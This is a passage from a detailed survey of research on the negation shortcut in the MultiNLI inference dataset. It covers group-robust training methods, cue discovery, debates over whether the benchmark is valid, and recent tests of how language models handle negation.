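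AGRO does not need anyone to name a cue. A second network gives each training pair a probability of belonging to each of nine groups. Its inputs are the pair's representation in a language model, the correct label, and the predictions of models that were not trained on that pair. This network learns to form groups on which the main model does badly, and the main model then learns to reduce its loss on the worst of those groups. The resulting model did better than standard training on both sets of pairs, without using group labels even to choose settings. On HANS, the test built for the overlap shortcut, it scored 73.1%, slightly below standard training's 74.6%, so the gain on MultiNLI's overlap pairs did not extend to HANS.

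Paranjape and colleagues looked at the groups it found. In one, hypotheses with "all", "only" or "solely" tended to be labelled neutral. In others, examples with opposites or mismatched numbers tended to be labelled contradiction. When annotators picked which of two examples belonged to a group, they were right 70% of the time across three datasets, against 50% for guessing, so the groups have some pattern people can recognise.

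It is harder to tell whether these patterns are shortcuts. Annotators also edited examples in ways they expected to change the model's answer. One edit removed "solely" from the hypothesis "Chapter 5 focuses solely on synergy", which was neutral given a premise about what the chapter focuses on. This changed the correct label to entailment, so a model that understood the sentence would also change its answer.

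There is some evidence that training against negation can help with overlap. Ravuru and Srivastava trained SCER on MultiNLI with only the negation attribute, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 59.6%. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.3%, which is within the variation between runs. Just Train Twice, which uses no attribute, raised BERT's accuracy to 58.2%. SCER also puts extra weight on groups with many errors, so the improvement may come from the emphasis on difficult pairs in general and have little to do with negation.

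### When a second cue takes over

Nobody knows all the cues in MultiNLI, so it is hard to tell what a model uses once it stops using one of them. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, avoided this problem by building six small tasks with two planted cues. They trained BERT to ignore the first cue and measured how its use of the second changed.

In one task, the model had to recognise synonyms and opposites. The premise might be "What the group hate most is the sickness", with "sickness" changed to "illness" in the hypothesis. For the first cue, "hate" became "like" in entailments and "love" in the other pairs. For the second, both sentences began with a phrase such as "What we think", and the two phrases matched only in entailments. The cues were independent of each other and of the real answer, so if a model ignored a cue, its answers would match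 the cue 50% of the time.

The table gives this rate of agreement for standard training and for a product of experts, which trains the main model alongside a second model that uses only the first cue. The last column gives accuracy on test pairs with neither cue.

| Task | Agreement with first cue | Agreement with second cue | Accuracy without cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the first numbers of two lists | 98.6% → 50.2% | 53.4% → 60.3% | 94.5% → 94.0% |
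| Compare the sums of the first five numbers | 97.8% → 49.9% | 60.6% → 62.7% | 83.0% → 80.8% |
| Test whether such a sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 97.9% → 50.2% | 68.7% → 99.2% | 49.9% → 50.0% |
| Tell synonyms from opposites | 90.2% → 49.5% | 75.0% → 100% | 67.6% → 70.1% |
| Evaluate statements with "and" and "or" | 84.7% → 49.5% | 63.7% → 74.6% | 100% → 93.8% |
| Decide whom a pronoun refers to | 92.4% → 47.7% | 72.7% → 100% | 50.2% → 50.6% |

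The first cue lost its influence in all six tasks, so the method worked by the usual measure. But the second cue gained influence in all six, with the largest gains where BERT could not do the task at all. A model that cannot work out whether a sum is divisible by 7 has only the second cue left to reduce its loss. Reweighting the training examples gave the same pattern. A third method, which makes the model less confident on pairs whose label the first cue predicts, increased reliance on the second cue in three tasks and reduced it in the other three.

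Ravichander and colleagues then removed the second cue from the data. Training against the first cue still left accuracy on the pronoun task between 50% and 53%, so taking away the model's shortcuts was not enough to make it learn the task.

These results apply only partly to MultiNLI. The experiments did not include group DRO, and the planted cues were much stronger than negation, which is absent from 93% of hypotheses. BERT can also do much of MultiNLI without any single cue. Since the shift was smallest on the easiest tasks, it should be modest on MultiNLI, which is consistent with the few points that group DRO lost on overlap pairs. When Ravichander and colleagues made more of the training labels wrong, models trained with product of experts or reweighting relied more on the second cue. This is relevant to MultiNLI because its training labels were not checked.

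### Groups that do not match the cue

Group DRO can fail even on the cue it is meant to address if the groups are drawn badly. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* by splitting the four-word list into two attribute values, one for "nobody" and "nothing" and one for "no" and "never". Examples with none of these words had a third value. Combined with the three labels, these values give nine correct groups, which Zhou and colleagues then merged into three in a deliberately awkward way.

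| Merged group | No listed word | "Nobody" or "nothing" | "No" or "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 191,341 pairs | None | None |
| 2 | None | 1,406 contradictions | 1,318 entailments, 1,747 neutral |
| 3 | None | 215 entailments, 251 neutral | 9,897 contradictions |

Giving group 2 more weight weakens the link between "never" and contradiction, because the group contains the exceptions to that link. But it strengthens the link between "nobody" and contradiction. Giving group 3 more weight has the opposite effect on both links.

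For contradictions to make up a third of the weight on hypotheses with "no" or "never", group 2 needs about 2.8 times the total weight of group 3. For the same balance with "nobody" or "nothing", group 3 needs about 14 times the total weight of group 2. Group DRO can change only the weights of whole groups, so it cannot achieve this balance for both pairs of words at once.

Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa five times with each method and scored every run on the nine correct groups. Group DRO reached 77.9% on the worst group when it trained with the nine groups and 69.7% when it trained with the merged ones, slightly below standard training's 70.8%. The smallest of the nine groups probably has only about 130 test pairs, which would put the standard error of each score near 4 points, but the results on other datasets make chance an unlikely explanation for the drop. On CelebA, a dataset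 of celebrity photographs, merging the groups lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 86.1% to 42.9%, close to the 40.1% of standard training.

That arrangement of CelebA was artificial too, but Group DRO also failed with a more natural one. Zhou and colleagues took a set of tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal and grouped them by the writer's apparent dialect alone. Group DRO scored 35.2% with these groups and 56.0% with groups based on both dialect and label, while standard training scored 34.3%.

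Their remedy, group-conditional DRO, also adjusts weights inside each group so that the pairs with the highest losses count for more. On MultiNLI with the merged groups, it scored 75.3%. It gave extra weight to pairs with negation and a label other than contradiction, although the merged groups did not identify these pairs. Zhou and colleagues used the nine correct groups in the validation set to choose models, so the method still partly depended on them.

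The ordinary negation split has a milder form of the same mismatch. It groups entailments that have "not" in the hypothesis with tens of thousands of entailments that have no negation, so group DRO cannot raise their weight without also raising the weight of the others.

### How quickly the groups multiply

The obvious response is to add attributes, but each new yes-or-no cue splits every existing group in two, so crossing the three labels with k cues gives 3 × 2^k groups. The table shows how small the groups become when the 206,175 training pairs and 123,712 test pairs of the 2019 split are divided this way.

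| Cues | Groups | Average training pairs per group | Average test pairs per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 34,363 | 20,619 |
| 2 | 12 | 17,181 | 10,309 |
| 5 | 96 | 2,148 | 1,289 |
| 10 | 3,072 | 67 | 40 |

Average accuracy makes models look better than they are, because the cues are rare and the groups of interest are the smallest. The test set has 886 marked entailments. If a second cue occurs in 10% of them, the group with both cues has about 89 pairs, and a score of 66% on it has a standard error of 5 points. Adding a third, equally common cue leaves about nine pairs, so a single pair changes the group's accuracy by 11 points. Worst-group accuracy over all 96 groups would then mostly reflect chance in the smallest groups.

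The number of groups may matter less for training. In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on CelebA without gender labels, although gender is the cue that misleads models about hair colour. They formed 2 × 2^5 = 64 groups from hair colour and five other yes-or-no attributes. Worst-group accuracy was still far higher than with standard training.

This seems to conflict with the failure Zhou and colleagues found on the same photographs with only two groups. The results probably differ because of what the groups separate. One of the five attributes in 2019 was whether the person wore lipstick, which is closely related to gender, so blond men were still mostly apart from blond women. In the two merged groups, every blond man shared a group with tens of thousands of dark-haired women. Group DRO apparently still works with many unnecessary divisions, as long as the necessary one is among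 them. Someone therefore still has to include an attribute close to the real cue, which on MultiNLI requires already suspecting that cue.

Another way to limit the number of groups is to treat the cues one at a time. Ten cues then give 10 × 6 = 60 overlapping groups, and each pair belongs to ten of them. But a sample balanced for one cue may not be balanced for the others.

### Balancing thousands of words

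Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, worked with as many individual words as they could instead of with groups. To test whether a model had learned many word cues at once, they took the 50 words most strongly tied to each label by the z-statistic that Gardner and colleagues had used, leaving out very common words such as "the". A test pair counts as usual if it contains one of the selected words and has the label tied to that word, and as unusual if it has another label. A pair with several of the words can be both.

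If the model has not learned the cues, its errors should fall at random across usual and unusual pairs. Suppose it gets all six usual pairs right but only one of the four unusual pairs. There are 120 ways to distribute seven correct answers over ten pairs, and in four of them all six usual pairs are correct. The probability of a result this lopsided by chance is therefore 4/120, or 3.3%.

For RoBERTa-large trained on SNLI, the probability was at most 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ in each of three runs. Of the 2,381 SNLI training pairs with "nobody" in either sentence, 2,368 are contradictions. Unusual pairs may also be harder or more often mislabelled, a weakness the test shares with worst-group accuracy.

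Serrano and colleagues then tried to remove the cues from the data. They gave every training pair i a weight q(i), with the weights adding up to 1, and looked for weights such that, for every word and every label:

(total weight of pairs with the word and the label) / (total weight of pairs with the word) = 1 / (number of labels)

They applied this to every word that occurred at least 100 times and at least once with each label. This gave thousands of conditions on one set of weights, so they minimised the squared deviations instead of requiring an exact solution.

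The weights brought the words closer to balance in SNLI and in two datasets for other tasks, but not in MultiNLI, so Serrano and colleagues retrained models only on the other three. These models relied somewhat less on the word cues, but still relied on them strongly, including the models without pretraining. One possible reason is that putting a large weight on a few unusual pairs does not make them more varied. The team also found that balancing single words had made two-word phrases more predictive of the label. A model can then recover the old association from the phrases, as Schwartz and Stanovsky had warned. Serrano and colleagues concluded that one probably cannot balance words and phrases at the same time.

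Generating new pairs avoids the shortage of unusual ones. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022), Wu, Gardner and colleagues trained a language model to produce inference pairs and discarded those that would strengthen a correlation, again measured by z-statistics. Models trained on the resulting versions of SNLI and MultiNLI did better on several test sets designed so that shortcuts fail. The filter works only on features specified in advance, and generated sentences may introduce new cues, as GPT-4's did in the 2024 experiments with SNLI's instructions.

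### Cues proposed by a language model

The system that Ravuru and Srivastava described in August 2026 also finds the cues. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches from a sample of 5,000 MultiNLI training pairs, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair.
2. A second language model checks whether the code matches the description. The system merges near-duplicates and keeps patterns that are statistically tied to a label in one part of the sample and again in another.
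3. GPT-4o rewrites pairs so that the pattern disappears and the correct label stays the same.
4. The system compares the trained model's predictions before and after. If the probability of the suggested label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the cue counts as one the model uses.

The first step produced 625 candidates, and ten remained after the second step. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of the label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent. Coverage is the share of that label's pairs that have the cue. The change in probability, in percentage points, is apparently BERT's.

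| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Coverage | Change | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 38.7% | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 26.2% | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
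| Negation word or contraction in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 6.4% | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | −6.8 | Yes | No |
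| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 2.0% | −6.7 | Yes | No |
| Words like "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6% | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | −7.4 | No | No |

The paper's introduction gives 2.86 as the odds ratio for "never", but in the detailed results that figure is for a list of 21 forms, including "not" and contractions such as "didn't". The four-word list has an odds ratio of 7.4, calculated from the group sizes of the 2019 split. Words from the longer list appear in far more hypotheses, but they are a weaker cue. About 53% of the hypotheses that contain them are contradictions, compared with 76% for the four words.

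These figures nearly supply the missing count of "not" in MultiNLI's hypotheses. If the labels are equally common, about 20% of hypotheses contain one of the 21 forms, and about 9% of all pairs contain one but are not contradictions. With the four-word list, that share is 1.7%. So in the 2019 training set, the groups that are supposed to have no negation include roughly 15,000 pairs in which negation suggests the wrong label. The estimate is based on a sample of 5,000 pairs or fewer, and the search missed capitalised words and words followed by punctuation.

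BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six, with the same result in all three training runs. The three cues that only BERT used are all associated with the contradiction label, and Ravuru and Srivastava call RoBERTa immune to them. That immunity is narrow, because RoBERTa still responded to plain negation in the hypothesis. The three cues are also rare combinations, tested on 47 to 78 pairs each, compared with 421 for plain negation.

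The tenth cue, which had the highest odds ratio, did not have a significant effect on either model. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. That principle is sound, but this cue is a weak example of it. Removing the cue lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points, about as much as removing plain negation did. The effect missed significance because only 27 pairs were available, and they calculate that a test of that size would detect such an effect about a third of the time.

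The edits have two further limits. When a pair has several cues, GPT-4o removes them together, so the measured change is an upper bound on any one cue's contribution. The edits can also remove a listed word but keep the negation. One hypothesis denies that temples in Nepal can be pagodas, on the grounds that "no one knows this construction style". The edited version uses "cannot" and "unknown", which are not on the list, so the pair counts as free of negation though it is just as negative. In such cases the experiment tests whether BERT responds to particular words rather than to negation.

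Training against the cues the system had found did help with overlap. A product of experts with extra weight on rare combinations of cue and label raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points. Single-word cues, which don't span both sentences, were enough for part of that gain. Standard training scored 52.4%, while a plain product of experts scored 60.5% with the ten single words most closely tied to a label and 63.8% with the system's cues. The single-word result comes from one run, and HANS scores vary a lot between runs, so the 3-point advantage of the system's cues is uncertain.

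Ravuru and Srivastava also repeated the edits on retrained models to see whether the models had stopped using the cues. Retraining only BERT's last layer on the balanced groups reduced the average effect of an edit by 62%, the largest reduction of the four methods they checked. But the same procedure had made BERT much worse at the pairs on which the cues mislead, cutting its worst-group accuracy on the negation groups to 37.9%.

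## 2024 to 2026: Whether the split measures what it is used for

Researchers use the negation split to find out which training methods keep models from relying on misleading cues. Its rankings of those methods are useful only if they carry over to other data. In 2024 three researchers at Meta tested this and concluded that MultiNLI is not a valid benchmark for this purpose. Their evidence is too weak for that conclusion, mainly because it compares a text model with image models. A separate problem is that nobody appears to have published a worst-group score on the split for a current language model.

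### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, started from the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published for SubpopBench. The datasets often disagreed about which methods were best. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups came first on Waterbirds and second to last on NICO++, a set of pictures of objects in settings such as grass and water. Averaging over datasets hides such disagreements, so Bell and colleagues proposed three requirements for a benchmark:

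- Standard training fails on some group. They measured this by the standard deviation of a standard model's accuracy across the groups.
- Different methods get different scores. Here they used the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- The benchmark agrees with similar benchmarks more than with dissimilar ones, which they call convergent validity.

The third requirement needs a measure of how similar two benchmarks are. For this they introduced a statistic called K:

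K = log [ p(correct labels | reweighted model) / p(correct labels | standard model) ]

Both probabilities are for the test examples in the worst group. The two models use the same network, BERT for text and ResNet-50 for images. Training for the reweighted model gives each example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, so a marked entailment in MultiNLI counts 44 times as much as an unmarked one. A high K means the model predicts the worst group much better when training discourages it from using the cue.

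Bell and colleagues plotted each benchmark's agreement with the others (the correlation between the methods' scores) against the difference in K, and fitted a straight line. Convergent validity is how steeply the line falls. For Waterbirds it is 0.41, so the correlation with another benchmark drops by 0.41 for each unit of difference in K.

The table gives a selection of the results. ImageNetBG tests object recognition on changed backgrounds, and MetaShift has cats and dogs indoors and outdoors.

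| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |

MultiNLI meets the first two requirements but fails the third, because its agreement with other benchmarks does not depend on K. In the discussion section, Bell and colleagues write that MultiNLI does not satisfy the three requirements, which must mean that it does not satisfy all three. They add that they object to MultiNLI's later use for a purpose it was not made for, not to the dataset itself, which Williams and colleagues built to test inference.

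The choice of benchmarks affects which method one would recommend. Group DRO did best on average over all the benchmarks, but resampling, which draws training examples equally from the groups, did best over those that Bell and colleagues considered valid. Resampling then beat group DRO on six of nine datasets, though its average gain over all nine was only 0.7 points.

### What a negative K means

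The values are so small that they are probably averages per example, although the formula does not divide by the number of test examples. If so, and if the logarithms are natural, a K of −0.15 means that reweighting multiplied the typical probability of the correct label by 0.86, which would lower a probability of 0.60 under standard training to about 0.52. For CelebA, the factor would be about 11.

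Reweighting therefore made BERT slightly worse on the group it was meant to help. This fits the 2019 result for upweighting, which also scored a little below standard training. If the rare groups are too small to be weighted so heavily, a negative K could reflect a weakness of reweighting even if negation is a harmful cue.

Bell and colleagues prefer K to mutual information because a cue's effect depends on the model as well as the data. They argue that the effect varies with how strongly the cue is associated with the label, how easily a model can detect the cue, and how hard the intended task is. When they replaced the backgrounds in Waterbirds with noise, K fell but mutual information stayed the same. The two measures also rank the text datasets differently. Yang and colleagues list a mutual information of 0.03 for MultiNLI and 0.02 for CivilComments, yet CivilComments has a far higher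 K.

Other results on the split suggest that standard training has a weakness that other methods can correct. When Yang and colleagues provided group labels and tuned every method, worst-group accuracy was 66.8% for standard training, 68.8% for reweighting, 72.3% for resampling and 76.0% for group DRO. Resampling is essentially the upweighting that failed in 2019, so that failure seems to have depended on the settings.

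Bell and colleagues also calculated K with group DRO instead of reweighting. The two forms of K had a correlation of 0.97 across all their datasets and modified versions, though there could still be an exception. Group DRO scores about nine points above standard training on MultiNLI's worst group, so its form of K is probably positive for MultiNLI.

Another concern is that Bell and colleagues describe training both models for K at a learning rate of 0.001. This is 100 times SubpopBench's default for BERT (0.00001) and 10 times the highest rate allowed in its search for better settings (0.0001). At very high rates, BERT often learns nothing and gives the same probabilities for every input. MultiNLI's labels are equally common, so two such failed models would each give every label a probability of about a third, and K would be close to zero. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened. Bell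 and colleagues found that K changes little with the learning rate on nine datasets, but MultiNLI was not one of them.

### Too few benchmarks to compare

Bell and colleagues note that K depends on the model, so values from BERT and ResNet are not comparable. For this reason, they did not look for the benchmark closest to CivilComments when they tested their advice on choosing a method. But they calculate each benchmark's convergent validity by comparing it with all the others, so MultiNLI's value of −0.04 depends largely on differences between BERT's K and ResNet's.

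CivilComments is the only other text dataset in the study. Following the rule strictly leaves MultiNLI's line with a single point, which is not enough to fit a slope. The study therefore cannot show that MultiNLI lacks convergent validity, but it also provides no evidence that MultiNLI has it.

The test would be hard for MultiNLI to pass even if the networks were the same. MetaShift is among the benchmarks whose K is closest to MultiNLI's, and the scores of the methods tested on it have a standard deviation of only about 3 points. Much of the methods' ranking on MetaShift may therefore be chance, which would keep any other benchmark's ranking from matching it closely.

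The spread of 10.89 across methods on MultiNLI also looks too high. The 19 methods that Yang and colleagues scored with group labels range from 63.0% to 76.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Bell and colleagues ran their own experiments with 22 methods, and one failed run at about 20% would be enough to produce a spread of 10.89. They acknowledge that outliers can affect the spread. A spread of 3.3 would still be slightly above MetaShift's, which they accept as sufficient.

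Meeting the first requirement shows only that the groups differ in accuracy, not that reliance on negation words causes the difference.

Apparently no one has published a reply to Bell and colleagues or used K in later work. Researchers have continued to score methods on the split, though they sometimes describe it differently. The 2024 method paper *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* lists MultiNLI as a dataset with imbalanced attributes and uses the term "spurious correlations" only for three other datasets, in line with the classification by Yang and colleagues.

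### Other doubts about robustness benchmarks

One can also test convergent validity without K. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank AI models, and finds that safety benchmarks often correlate more with capability benchmarks than with one another. To test the negation split in a similar way, one could train models by many methods and check whether their worst-group scores predict their results on new negated pairs, such as those by Hossain and colleagues. All the models would be text models, so the problem with K would not arise.

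*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most leading datasets for testing models on data unlike their training data contain no change that would make a spurious feature harmful. On such datasets, standard training often does best, and models with higher accuracy on familiar data tend to have higher accuracy on the new data. The negation split partly avoids this problem by scoring each group separately. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* supports looking at subsets. It identifies subsets of widely used benchmarks, some containing more than half of the test data, on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse.

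Worst-group accuracy also does not show how far one can trust a model's answers. Precision, the share of the pairs given a label that really have that label, does. Yang and colleagues found that across several datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst label. On MultiNLI the lowest precision for any label was 76.0% with standard training, 74.7% with group DRO and 70.7% with resampling. Group DRO thus lowered this precision by only 1.3 points while gaining nine points of accuracy on the worst group, whereas resampling lowered it by 5.3 points for a smaller gain.

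### No published score for a current model

Nobody appears to have published worst-group accuracy on the 2019 split for a current frontier model, either prompted or fine-tuned. Most published scores are for BERT, with some for RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava still used BERT and RoBERTa in August 2026.

Inference datasets are now rarely used to evaluate large language models. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that among the papers announcing major models, only GPT-3's reported a score on such a dataset. They tested six Llama and Mistral models on MultiNLI and four other inference datasets. The models did poorly without examples in the prompt, but much better with even one. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones, so MultiNLI is still useful for comparing models.

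A worst-group score would mean something different for a prompted model than for BERT. BERT learns the negation cue from the split's own training pairs, but a prompted model may never have trained on them. If it did badly on entailments that contain a negation word, the cause could be an association learned from other text, a general difficulty with negation, or wrong labels.

A model could also do well on the split because it had trained on the test pairs. About 95% of the pairs in the 2019 split come from MultiNLI's public training file, so roughly 118,000 of the 123,712 test pairs have been available online with their labels for years. Fine-tuning a model on the standard training file and then scoring it on the split tests it mostly on its own training data.

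Madaan and colleagues looked for signs of such contamination in the official development set. They trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and marked the evaluation pairs that shared eight-token sequences with the training text. This marked much of MultiNLI, but removing those pairs hardly changed either model's accuracy. They suspect the overlap comes from the premises, which are from published sources.

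That is reassuring about those two models, but only partly so about others. The smaller model did no better than chance on MultiNLI, so it had clearly not memorised the answers. The study also covered only the first stage of training, on general text, and developers can use labelled inference pairs later, when they train a model to follow instructions.

### Negation clauses in prompts

The closest tests of large language models add irrelevant clauses to MultiNLI pairs, as the 2018 stress test did. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) attached one of six phrases to each hypothesis in 3,000 development pairs. Three phrases, such as "and no square is a circle", contain a word from the four-word list, and the other three, such as "and green is not red", use "not". For comparison, they made another set by adding phrases without negation, such as "and red is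 red", five times at various positions.

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy with four kinds of prompt, including some with solved examples and some with instructions to reason step by step.

| Prompt | Original pairs | Clause with negation | Clauses without negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 85.6% | 54.3% | 67.4% |
| Examples | 83.9% | 49.7% | 69.7% |
| No examples, step by step | 81.3% | 58.3% | 75.2% |
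| Examples, step by step | 83.0% | 67.3% | 74.7% |

Clauses without negation lowered GPT-4's accuracy, but clauses with negation lowered it more in every setting. Step-by-step reasoning with examples cut the loss from negation from 31 points to 16. The pattern did not hold for every model. With step-by-step reasoning and no examples, Gemini-Pro scored higher with the negation clauses (65.2%) than with the others (58.2%).

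These results have the same weaknesses as the 2018 test, since the added clause is odd and accuracy alone does not show which wrong label a model chose. Some of the phrases are also not true by definition. A careful reader could label a hypothesis ending in "and history never change" as neutral, because the premise does not mention history. The models are also old, so the figures are a poor guide to what models could do in late 2026.

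### Tests of negation from 2026

More recent studies of negation use other tasks. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) tested six open models on unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each sentence had a correct answer and a wrong one that would have been correct without the negation. The test had 648 items, made from 162 questions and four templates.

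The models gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one for 92% to 97% of the positive sentences but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the negation still raised the probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one in at least 95% of the items, but often not by enough to make the correct answer more probable.

To find the cause, the researchers switched off attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, in the later layers of each network. Accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 64% and 69%. They concluded that the models can process negation, but that late layers override it by favoring words that usually go with the negated concept. The researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same items they measured accuracy on, so these percentages are probably somewhat too high.

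In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues tested commercial models as well as open ones. They added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six datasets, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?", and counted how often a model changed its correct answer to the original question. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. The open models ranged from 28.9% to 62.6%.

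Models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Another possible explanation for some of these repetitions is that the models read "not" as a typing error, since people rarely ask what is not a country's capital. Neither commercial model is among the strongest available in late 2026.

Both studies found models behaving as if the negation were absent, whereas the shortcut behind the negation split would make a model give negation too much weight. These opposite faults would lower accuracy in different groups of the split, so for a current model, the accuracies of all six groups would be more informative than the lowest one alone.

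*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy on the same content differs greatly depending on whether the negation is a prefix or the word "not". The four-word list includes neither form, so the split cannot show this difference.

### Disputed labels and stronger models

As models improve, wrong and disputed labels account for more of their remaining errors. Madaan and colleagues read 40 MultiNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B had supposedly misclassified, and found some ambiguity in all of them. In one pair, the premise is that annexing Cuba is possible but would be unwelcome there, and the hypothesis is that annexation is a great idea. Of 100 people, 69 labeled the pair a contradiction and 31 labeled it neutral, as the model had.

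That pair comes from ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 people labelled each of about 1,500 MultiNLI pairs. The majority label differed from the original in 32% of cases. Replacing the original labels with the majority labels raised accuracy on these pairs from 64.0% to 69.7% for Llama 3.1 405B and from 57.7% to 67.5% for Llama 3.1 70B. The pairs are harder than most of MultiNLI, so the two labels would differ less often in the whole corpus.

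Even the original labels of the ChaosNLI pairs came from a vote of five people. Most labels in the 2019 split were never put to such a vote, so a strong model could lose many points in the small marked groups by answering correctly where the label is wrong. To interpret the model's score, researchers would first need several people to relabel the 886 marked entailments and 1,148 marked neutral pairs in the test set.
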